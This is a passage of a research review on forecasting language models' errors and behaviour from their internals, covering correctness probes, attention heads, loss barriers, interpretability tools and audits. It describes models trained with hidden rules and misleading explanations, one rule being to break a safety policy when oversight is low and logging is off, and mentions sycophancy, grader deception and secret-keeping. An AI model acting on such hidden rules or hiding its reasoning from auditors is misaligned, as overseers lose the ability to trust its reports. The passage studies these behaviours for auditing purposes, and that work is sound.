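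Campos and colleagues found that a high IIA did not reliably indicate that value probing would be informative in the two models that write code. In the layers of gpt-oss where IIA was between 0.91 and 0.95, value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random directions. It scored 0.56 to 0.68 in two earlier layers, where IIA was 0.54 to 0.64. In Qwen3-Coder, however, layers with an IIA of 0.95 remained informative. Researchers therefore have to test a variable's predictions on held-out answers, including wrong ones.

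### From ranking answers to catching errors

Huang and colleagues' test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This can make a predictor look more useful than it would be in practice, although it does not bias the AUC-ROC. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the right answers. In a balanced set, 80% of the flagged answers are errors. But with the different currency symbol, the model was right 91% of the time. Out of 100 such answers, the threshold would flag about 7 of the 9 errors and 18 of the 91 right answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

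Predicting errors this way also requires knowing the mechanism beforehand. Huang and colleagues took their programs from earlier research, some of which had needed a lot of manual work. For multiple choice, the program contains only the position of the chosen option, not the law or algebra needed to choose it. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge of the mechanism can still help, and the result with the misleading option gives this some support. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, however, confidence predicted errors better than the causal variables did.

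The experiments changed the prompts but not the task, so they do not show how well the method would work on an input that calls for a different procedure. The results on code suggest that this matters, since switching between kinds of programming task hurt performance more than switching between languages.

Finally, the method requires running the model on the test input to obtain the hidden state. It can identify a doubtful answer, but it cannot predict which kinds of input will cause errors. By contrast, the analysis of the bracket counter led researchers to expect errors on long nested lists. *Inside-Out* applies a related idea to vision transformers, using circuits to estimate how well a model will perform on a new set of unlabelled images. It too requires those images.

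### What correctness probes detect

Correctness probes don't require a known program, so other researchers have tried to make them transfer better between datasets. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven question datasets. Full hidden states and attention features did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When the test questions came from a different dataset, that lead shrank considerably, and simpler summaries, such as the model's highest token probabilities, kept more of their accuracy.

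A probe can also do well on a dataset by learning the wrong cue, such as length if the model's wrong answers there tend to be longer. To remove such cues, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Each answer appears equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so its length and style don't help the probe.

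These probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others, using three small models. They beat ordinary probes in five of the six tests. For Gemma-2-2b, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.769 on the first set to 0.654 and 0.541 on the other two, while the new probe's fell from 0.759 to 0.745 and 0.653. The new probes also read the hidden state at a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

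Nonlinear probes transferred better than linear ones in five of the six tests, whereas Srey and colleagues found that more flexible probes generally transferred worse. Bhandari and colleagues had more than 640,000 training pairs for each layer, which may have made it harder for a flexible probe to fit accidental patterns.

Even without such cues, a probe might detect whether the model believes its answer instead of whether the answer is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this by asking four models whether their own answers were correct. Lu then sorted the answers into four groups:

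| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Most answers fall into A or D, where belief and correctness agree. B and C can separate them, because a direction that tracks correctness should rank B above C, and one that tracks belief should rank C above B. From the average hidden state μ of each group, Lu calculated one direction for each:

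belief = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

Lu found these directions on mathematics questions and tested them on questions about films, then did the reverse. Among the answers in B and C, the belief direction identified those the model endorsed with an AUC-ROC between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441 at identifying the right answers, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A simpler direction, calculated only from the difference between right and wrong answers, also ranked C above B in all eight transfers.

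A probe of this kind would miss errors that a model makes with confidence. Lu selected answers on which the models gave a confident judgement, so the results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use. The results also cover only linear directions. Bhandari and colleagues' labels do not remove the problem, because a model's confidence in its answer would also help a probe predict whether "True" is accurate. Counterfactual simulation may have the same weakness when the expected answer comes from the model, since the model could repeat a confident wrong answer on every verified prompt.

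Huang and colleagues conclude that the features that predict correctness most robustly are those with a causal role in the model's behaviour. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) complicate this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes to separate true from false statements of five kinds, including definitions, ethical claims and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data worked in every case, so a general direction for truth existed even though training on a single kind of statement had not found it.

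The researchers tested whether such directions affect a smaller Llama model's answers to factual questions. They added each direction to the output of a middle layer and measured the change in log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer). Directions specific to one kind of data raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which detected falsehoods most widely, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the comparison may be biased against the general direction, which also reflects sycophancy, because the test questions were purely factual.

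## Predicting which rule a model follows from its attention patterns

Huang and colleagues estimated which inputs a single model would get wrong. Li and colleagues compared many models to see whether attention patterns on familiar inputs show which rule each model will follow on unfamiliar ones. The first version of their study, from July 2025, covered only networks that classify strings of brackets. They later added tests on held-out models and a second population of models that form English questions.

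### Bracket strings that fit two rules

The networks label strings of round brackets true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. A network could learn either of two rules for a string of length n:

- **Counting.** The string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting.** The string is true if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

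Every training string satisfies both rules, like "()(())", or neither, like "(())))", so a network can score 100% with either one. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(":

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Depth, o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

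The string has two opening and two closing brackets, so the counting rule labels it true. The nesting rule labels it false because the third symbol is a closing bracket with no open bracket to match, which takes the depth below zero. Li and colleagues call such a symbol a violation. They define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a network labels false, so a network that always follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that always follows the counting rule scores 0%.

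They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer and three strengths of weight decay, using 15 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each combination of these settings. All reached at least 99% on new in-distribution (ID) strings. On the OOD strings, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored 90% or more, but only three of those 28 scored 100%.

One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting but three-layer networks more likely to learn counting, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture. Changing only the random starting parameters or the order of the data could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

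### A third rule left over from early training

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 followed neither rule on the OOD strings. They labelled a string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket, so they accepted "())(" and rejected "))((", although counting would accept both and nesting would reject both. Their OOD accuracy was about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket.

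These networks did not rely on this rule for familiar strings. They scored at least 99% on those strings, whereas the rule would have mislabelled half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. Li and colleagues suspect a vestigial circuit, one that helped early in training and that the network later learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on others.

Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier seemed to use the first-symbol rule. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs, ended up counting. Li and colleagues did not locate the circuit, but if they are right, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can still determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

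### Heads that track violations

Each network gives its answer at an end-of-string token, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that token to every bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if, for some threshold t, its attention is at or above t for every violation and below t for every other symbol, or the reverse.

Suppose a head gives the four symbols of "())(" attention weights of 0.05, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.06. It tracks violations, because a threshold of 0.2 separates the third symbol, the only violation, from the rest. A head with weights of 0.05, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.06 does not, because the second symbol gets more attention than the third without being a violation.

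A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of symbol. Almost all of these heads are one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the last symbol is a violation, and to the other symbols otherwise. The table shows which positions each type attends to.

| String | Depths | Violation-detecting | Sign-matching |
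|---|---|---|---|
|)) (ID) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
|)((( (ID) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
|)( (OOD) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The counting rule requires only the two totals, whereas the nesting rule requires knowing whether there is a violation anywhere in the string. A hierarchical head computes information that only the nesting rule needs, which is a reason to expect a network with such a head to follow that rule. Of the networks with hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

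### How well the heads predict the rule

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, so the main comparison covers the 180 networks with two or three layers. Li and colleagues predicted that a network would score above 50% on the OOD strings if it had at least one hierarchical head on ID strings. This was correct for 96% of the networks with such a head (the precision), and 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one (the recall). The other 32% may track nesting without a readable attention pattern, which Wen and colleagues had proved possible.

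High precision is less impressive if most networks nest anyway, and only 2% of the two-layer networks clearly leaned towards counting. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted the rule for held-out networks and compared three predictors:

- **The head rule** uses only whether the network has a hierarchical head.
- **Attention statistics** describe the attention pattern without reference to violations, for example by its largest weight or how much of it falls on the last tenth of the string.
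- **Training settings** are the network's depth, number of heads and weight decay.

In the first test, they fitted the predictors to 150 randomly chosen networks and applied them to the other 120. In the second, they held out all 30 networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. The table shows the AUC-ROC for identifying the networks that nest.

| Predictor | Random networks held out | Whole setting held out |
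|---|---|---|
| Head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out networks had familiar settings, those settings predicted the rule better than the attention patterns did. With a new setting, knowing the settings barely helped, while the attention patterns were still useful. The second test is also harder because it leaves out the one-layer networks, which are easy to classify. The unlabelled statistics did at least as well as the head rule in both tests, so the advantage of the hierarchical head is that a person can understand why it should predict nesting.

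Hierarchical heads were also associated with higher OOD accuracy among networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every multilayer setting where some networks scored above 50% OOD and others below, at least three quarters of the networks with a hierarchical head scored at least as high as the typical network without one.

### Forming English questions

The second population consists of 79 language models that turn statements into yes-or-no questions. A model given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and these are the same word in all the training sentences.

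The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The models each have six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differ essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on in-distribution sentences, but they split into two groups on out-of-distribution ones.

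Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the model wrote the question, gave the main-clause auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention on at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. The presence of such a head predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. On held-out models, the AUC-ROC was 0.76.

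This signal is more ambiguous than the one for brackets, which may be why the precision is lower. The main-clause auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every ID sentence, so a head that just attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify.

### Ablation gives a different picture

To test whether the bracket networks depend on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help with nesting, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types of head predict nesting about equally well, but the sign-matching pattern hindered it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's pattern with its average, gave the same result.

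The string "())(" suggests a possible reason. A sign-matching head attends to the first, second and fourth symbols but not the third, which is the only one that shows the string is not nested. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that fails on out-of-distribution strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made them more common.

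The reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads by ID behaviour, as a forecaster would have to, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. Part of the difference is probably because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings became violation-detecting on OOD strings. The result shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and also hinder it, but the heads used for the forecast seem mostly to have supported nesting.

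Ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed any of this. It lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, an ablation that has no effect on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

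In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and did not affect in-distribution accuracy, so the heads predicted the rule but had no measurable role in carrying it out. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such a reversal can happen, not as a general pattern.

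### Does a predictive pattern have to be causal?

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) argued for this position early on in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, a workshop paper on the bracket task. They argued that a model's behaviour can be explained without intervening on it, because observation alone can predict what it does on new inputs. Li and colleagues go further and propose using such predictions to test interpretations, whether or not ablations confirm a causal role. They point to genetics, where red hair is associated with how people respond to painkillers, though nobody thinks hair colour causes the difference.

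By contrast, Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. They searched across a model's layers and token positions and found many locations that predicted errors on familiar prompts, but very few that still did so on altered ones. Intervening at those few locations also changed the model's answer.

The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues compare models, while Huang and colleagues compare inputs to one model. If training tends to produce a certain head in networks that learn to nest, researchers can use the head to identify those networks even if it contributes nothing to nesting. But a network has the same heads for every string, so the presence of a head cannot show which strings that network will get wrong. To predict those errors, researchers need something that varies with the input and affects the answer, such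 as the causal variables in counterfactual simulation.

The disagreement still matters when training changes. If an attention pattern is a side effect of learning a rule, it predicts the rule only while training produces both, and a new architecture might produce one without the other. The head rule was less accurate on unfamiliar training settings, though it stayed well above chance. A causal role doesn't guarantee reliable prediction either, since some heads in the bracket networks changed their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings.

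Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three. That rating is hard to reconcile with the results on brackets, at least for prediction. They also suggest using the geometry of hidden states to predict failures. For example, if a translation model's features for gender and profession are entangled, researchers could predict biased translations before seeing any. They say researchers must name a specific quantity in such a prediction, such as the angle between two subspaces, because several geometric explanations can fit the same failure.

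Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict a model's properties from its training, ideally before the run begins. They consider prediction necessary for a scientific theory but not sufficient, because someone could fit a curve to past runs without understanding what causes the pattern. For example, in Li and colleagues' comparison, the training settings gave the best predictions when those settings were familiar, but they failed on new ones and explained nothing about how the networks work.

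### Predicting the rule from the loss surface

Researchers can also compare models through their parameters. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the starting values of the final classifier.

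Some of them relied on shared words. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that ignores word order may say it does. To find these models without using such sentences, Juneja and colleagues mixed the parameters of each pair of models:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

They then measured the loss on familiar sentences as α went from 0 to 1. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier between them is 0.3. They took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between two models, and used these distances to cluster the models.

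| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on misleading sentences with shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The clusters were almost equally accurate on familiar sentences, but the larger one was three times as accurate on misleading ones. However, its models were more easily misled when the second sentence was a grammatical unit of the first. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses syntax, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. Barriers in the training loss gave similar predictions, so the method does not require held-out data.

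The method worked less well elsewhere. In recognising duplicate questions, the clusters' scores on rearranged questions differed by only about one percentage point. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, formed no clear clusters. The plain distance between two models' parameters also separated the BERT models well, so the barriers may not be the important factor.

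### Geometric markers in image classifiers

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for markers that predict when image classifiers will fail to generalise, much as medicine often uses cholesterol levels to predict disease before anyone understands the mechanism. They trained networks on ten classes of image, then froze them and trained a new linear classifier on each network's hidden states to recognise other classes. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes differed widely in how well they transferred to the new ones.

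The hidden states for each class form a cloud of points. If a researcher projects the clouds onto randomly chosen dimensions, a straight boundary can still separate them as long as enough dimensions remain. Chou and colleagues use a formula for the number required:

N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds and R their spread relative to their centres. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than it needs to in order to separate them. With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers N from 11.1 to 8.9, so the familiar classes become easier to separate.

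Yet networks with lower D and Ψ tended to do worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had specialised too much, relying on a few features that were enough for the training classes. The pattern held across several architectures, two training algorithms and two sets of new classes, and D and Ψ predicted transfer much more consistently than ID accuracy did.

They then tested the markers on 20 public architectures, each available with an older set of parameters and a newer one that is more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. For 14 architectures, both markers predicted that the same set would transfer better. It did so in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across nine new datasets. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all 20 architectures.

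The gap overstates how discriminating the markers were. They predicted better transfer from the older parameters for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older set would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%, so much of the markers' success reflects one difference between the old and new training methods. The markers did correctly pick the newer set for the one architecture where it transferred better on eight of the nine datasets.

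Geometric markers can also fail when the kind of shift changes. Chou and colleagues found that ID accuracy was the best predictor for corrupted images of the original classes, such as noisy or pixelated ones. *Neural Coherence* (2025) measured how similar a network's hidden states are to one another. This similarity correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on new tasks in one setting, but positively in others, so a researcher who did not know which setting applied could choose the worst model instead of the best. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) measured how distinct the classes were in the products of weights and activations, but it examined only a few models and did not forecast OOD accuracy.

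### Obstacles in larger models

Li and colleagues could compare many networks because each was small. The bracket networks had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question-forming models had about 19 million. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of a large language model for such a comparison. Li and colleagues expect individual heads and random variation between training runs to matter less in larger models.

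Their tasks also had two known candidate rules, so they knew what to look for in the attention patterns and how to check the forecast. For most of what language models do, researchers cannot list the possible rules in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more open-ended kind of prediction by asking AI agents how changes to a prompt would alter a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

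## Whether access to internals beats watching the outputs

An accurate forecast from a model's internals may be of little use if someone who sees only the outputs can forecast just as well. Huang and colleagues therefore compared their causal variables with the model's own confidence scores. Such a comparison is fair only if both sides have the same amount of data. A researcher who reads activations on 50 prompts has also seen 50 outputs, so someone who has seen only ten might forecast worse for that reason alone.

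### When asking the model would have been enough

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to overrate a tool. Suppose a researcher discovers a model's hidden rule by reading its activations. If the model would have stated the rule when asked, the tool was unnecessary. The paper calls this problem the elicitation confounder, because what looks like insight into the internals may only be a way of getting the model to reveal the rule.

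They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the examples of the model's behaviour, V any explanation it gives in words, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to X. Acc*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible forecast of Y from X, D and V, and Acc*(D, V, W) is the best accuracy when the forecaster has W as well. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

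I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation states the whole rule, Y is already certain, so I is zero and the tool cannot help. If I is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

The limit applies to ideal forecasters. A real forecaster may overlook a pattern in the examples that the tool's output makes obvious, so the tool may improve their predictions even if it adds no new information.

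### 720 models with hidden rules

To control what can be learned from the outputs, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B 720 times, each time to follow a different decision tree. Every input has ten named fields, and each tree uses one to four of them. In a scenario about breaking a safety policy, for example, the model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

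A third of the models learned to explain their answers correctly, a third learned only to answer yes or no, and the rest learned to give confident explanations that mention fields the rule doesn't use.

GPT-5.1 then saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, in most conditions along with one tool's output for the same ten inputs. It wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The researchers compared several tools:

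- **Gradient attribution** measures how strongly the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits responds to small changes in the embedding of each field. Relevance patching is a refined version.
- **The logit lens** applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, to show which tokens the model favours at that point.
- **SAE latents** come with automatic labels. The researchers picked those with the highest gradient scores.
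- **Circuit tracing** estimates how latents in different layers influence one another and the answer.

The table shows the percentage of the 90 answers that the forecaster got right, averaged over the models. The margins of error are about 2 points.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
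| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the models' explanations worked best when those explanations were faithful. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable gain.

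The advantage of relevance patching depended on the number of examples and the number of fields in the rule. With three examples, it led by about 10 points where explanations were absent or misleading. With ten examples and no explanations, it led by 6.5 points for rules with two fields, but for rules with four fields every language-model forecaster scored between 57% and 61%. Relevance patching still identified more of the right fields in the four-field rules, but ten examples were too few to recover the exact thresholds.

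Part of the gain was also possible without access to internals. A simple program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes on each new input. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, about as well as the gradient methods. However, the program was written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

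### What the tools were reading

Zhong and colleagues then examined why most of the tools did not help. In 80 models that decide whether to buy a car, they used each tool's output to score the importance of each field. They measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the rule used that field.

| Method | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
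|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE latents, by activity | 10% | 2% |
| SAE latents, by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

For example, the logit lens might give the car's colour a high score in every model, whether or not colour affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most readouts reflect the input's content, while gradients reflect what determines the output. This explains the logit lens results well, but not fully those of the gradient-selected SAE latents in the accuracy comparison, since their scores tracked neither factor.

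An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the forecaster. It gained only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new source of information in the model.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on such simple rules is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. But the test may have been unusually hard for SAEs and circuit tracing. Both used a public set of latents that other researchers had trained before the fine-tuning, so no latent could have been trained to represent the hidden rules.

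### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, takes thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, collects 30 responses to each and picks out surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

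These experiments supply the right answers for a forecasting test. The forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The test uses only clear cases, in which the measured change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Some forecasters could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

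- **An activation oracle** is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model for this, inserting the activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt.
- **A natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in ordinary text, without a question.
- **An SAE** lists the 15 most active latents at each chosen token, with their labels.

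In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the autoencoder from two copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as it does for an SAE, but this objective does not require the description to be true. The researchers found that general themes in the descriptions were more reliable than details such as names and quotations.

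They also found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found instead that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can lower performance on some auditing tests.

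None of the tools improved the forecasts. The table shows the AUC-ROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B, with three different models as the forecaster.

| Available to the forecaster | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
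| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools changed the forecasters' answers, sometimes for the better. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour without linking them, and both were already visible in the conversation. Only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour had any description stating that one caused the other.

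A description can also suggest the wrong cause. In one conversation, Gemma filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The forecaster therefore lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter, although the change eliminated the behaviour.

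### Why this may understate the tools' value

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so nobody needs a tool for these questions. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use such tools where they cannot check the answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The behaviours in CHIVE are fairly simple, and a model might represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, more distinctly.

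The test also limited the tools to reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because changing the prompt or the activations could amount to running the experiment. Their results therefore do not cover activation patching or methods that analyse parameters or circuits. Some edits may also have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

Even so, they regard the result as a bad sign for harder cases and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. For example, the claim that a model "viewed" a forbidden shortcut as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut had it viewed it as illegitimate. The tools failed to improve this kind of prediction about what a model would do in changed circumstances.

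### Better forecasts from the outputs

The comparison also depends on how well the forecaster that sees only outputs uses them. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and on new examples the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. To test whether a model benefits from access to its own internal state, they trained a Llama model on the same data about the smaller Qwen model. The Llama model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse experiment, with Qwen predicting Llama, gave the same result.

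In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict, from the written reasoning in a single response, how likely a model is to repeat its answer and how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation.

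This method still needs some access to the model, because each forecaster starts as a copy of the model it studies. The forecasters did worse when Levy and colleagues replaced the copied parameters with random ones. The model's own parameters help to extract information from the text that an ordinary reader misses.

### Robots that are about to fail

Internals had a clearer advantage in one study of robots. The robots' control models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) notes that such models can do very well on standard tests but fail after a small change, such as moving the camera.

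Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, predict these failures from three quantities, calculated over the most recent steps:

- **The entropy of the actions** shows how varied they are. It falls when the robot freezes and rises when it moves erratically.
- **The mutual information between successive actions** shows how well each one predicts the next. It falls in every kind of failure they examined.
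- **The mutual information between an action and the change around it** falls when, for example, the robot behaves as if it were holding an object it never picked up.

The researchers normally calculate these quantities from the control model's internal representations of its actions and surroundings. For comparison, they calculated them instead from the robot's movements and joint positions, which are visible from outside. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

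| Source of action data | Source of state data | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| Internal | External | 0.876 | 0.730 |
| External | Internal | 0.897 | 0.761 |
| External | External | 0.880 | 0.794 |

Using internals raised the score from 0.794 to 0.865 in new conditions, but only when both kinds of data were internal. It made no difference in familiar conditions. The score for new conditions averages only two cases, a switch to a different control model and a move from simulation to a real robot.

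The comparison also slightly favours internals, because the internal state data include features from the camera images, which someone outside the model could also look at, while the external data contain only joint positions. But the images cannot fully explain the result, because combining internal state data with external action data did worse than using no internals.

Access to internals did not by itself make a detector reliable across control models. SAFE, an earlier detector that learns from a control model's activations, did about as well on average as Yang and colleagues' method in familiar conditions. When they applied both to a different control model, SAFE scored 0.50 and their method scored 0.90. By contrast, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports that Mahato and Ren could read signs of approaching failure from one control model's activations even when the visual conditions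 changed.

### Audits of models with planted goals

The tools that failed in CHIVE have done better at finding secrets that researchers trained into a model. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found the word 21% of the time with an activation oracle, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. The oracle beat earlier internals-based tools on all three kinds of secret tested, but it matched or beat the best outputs-only method on only two.

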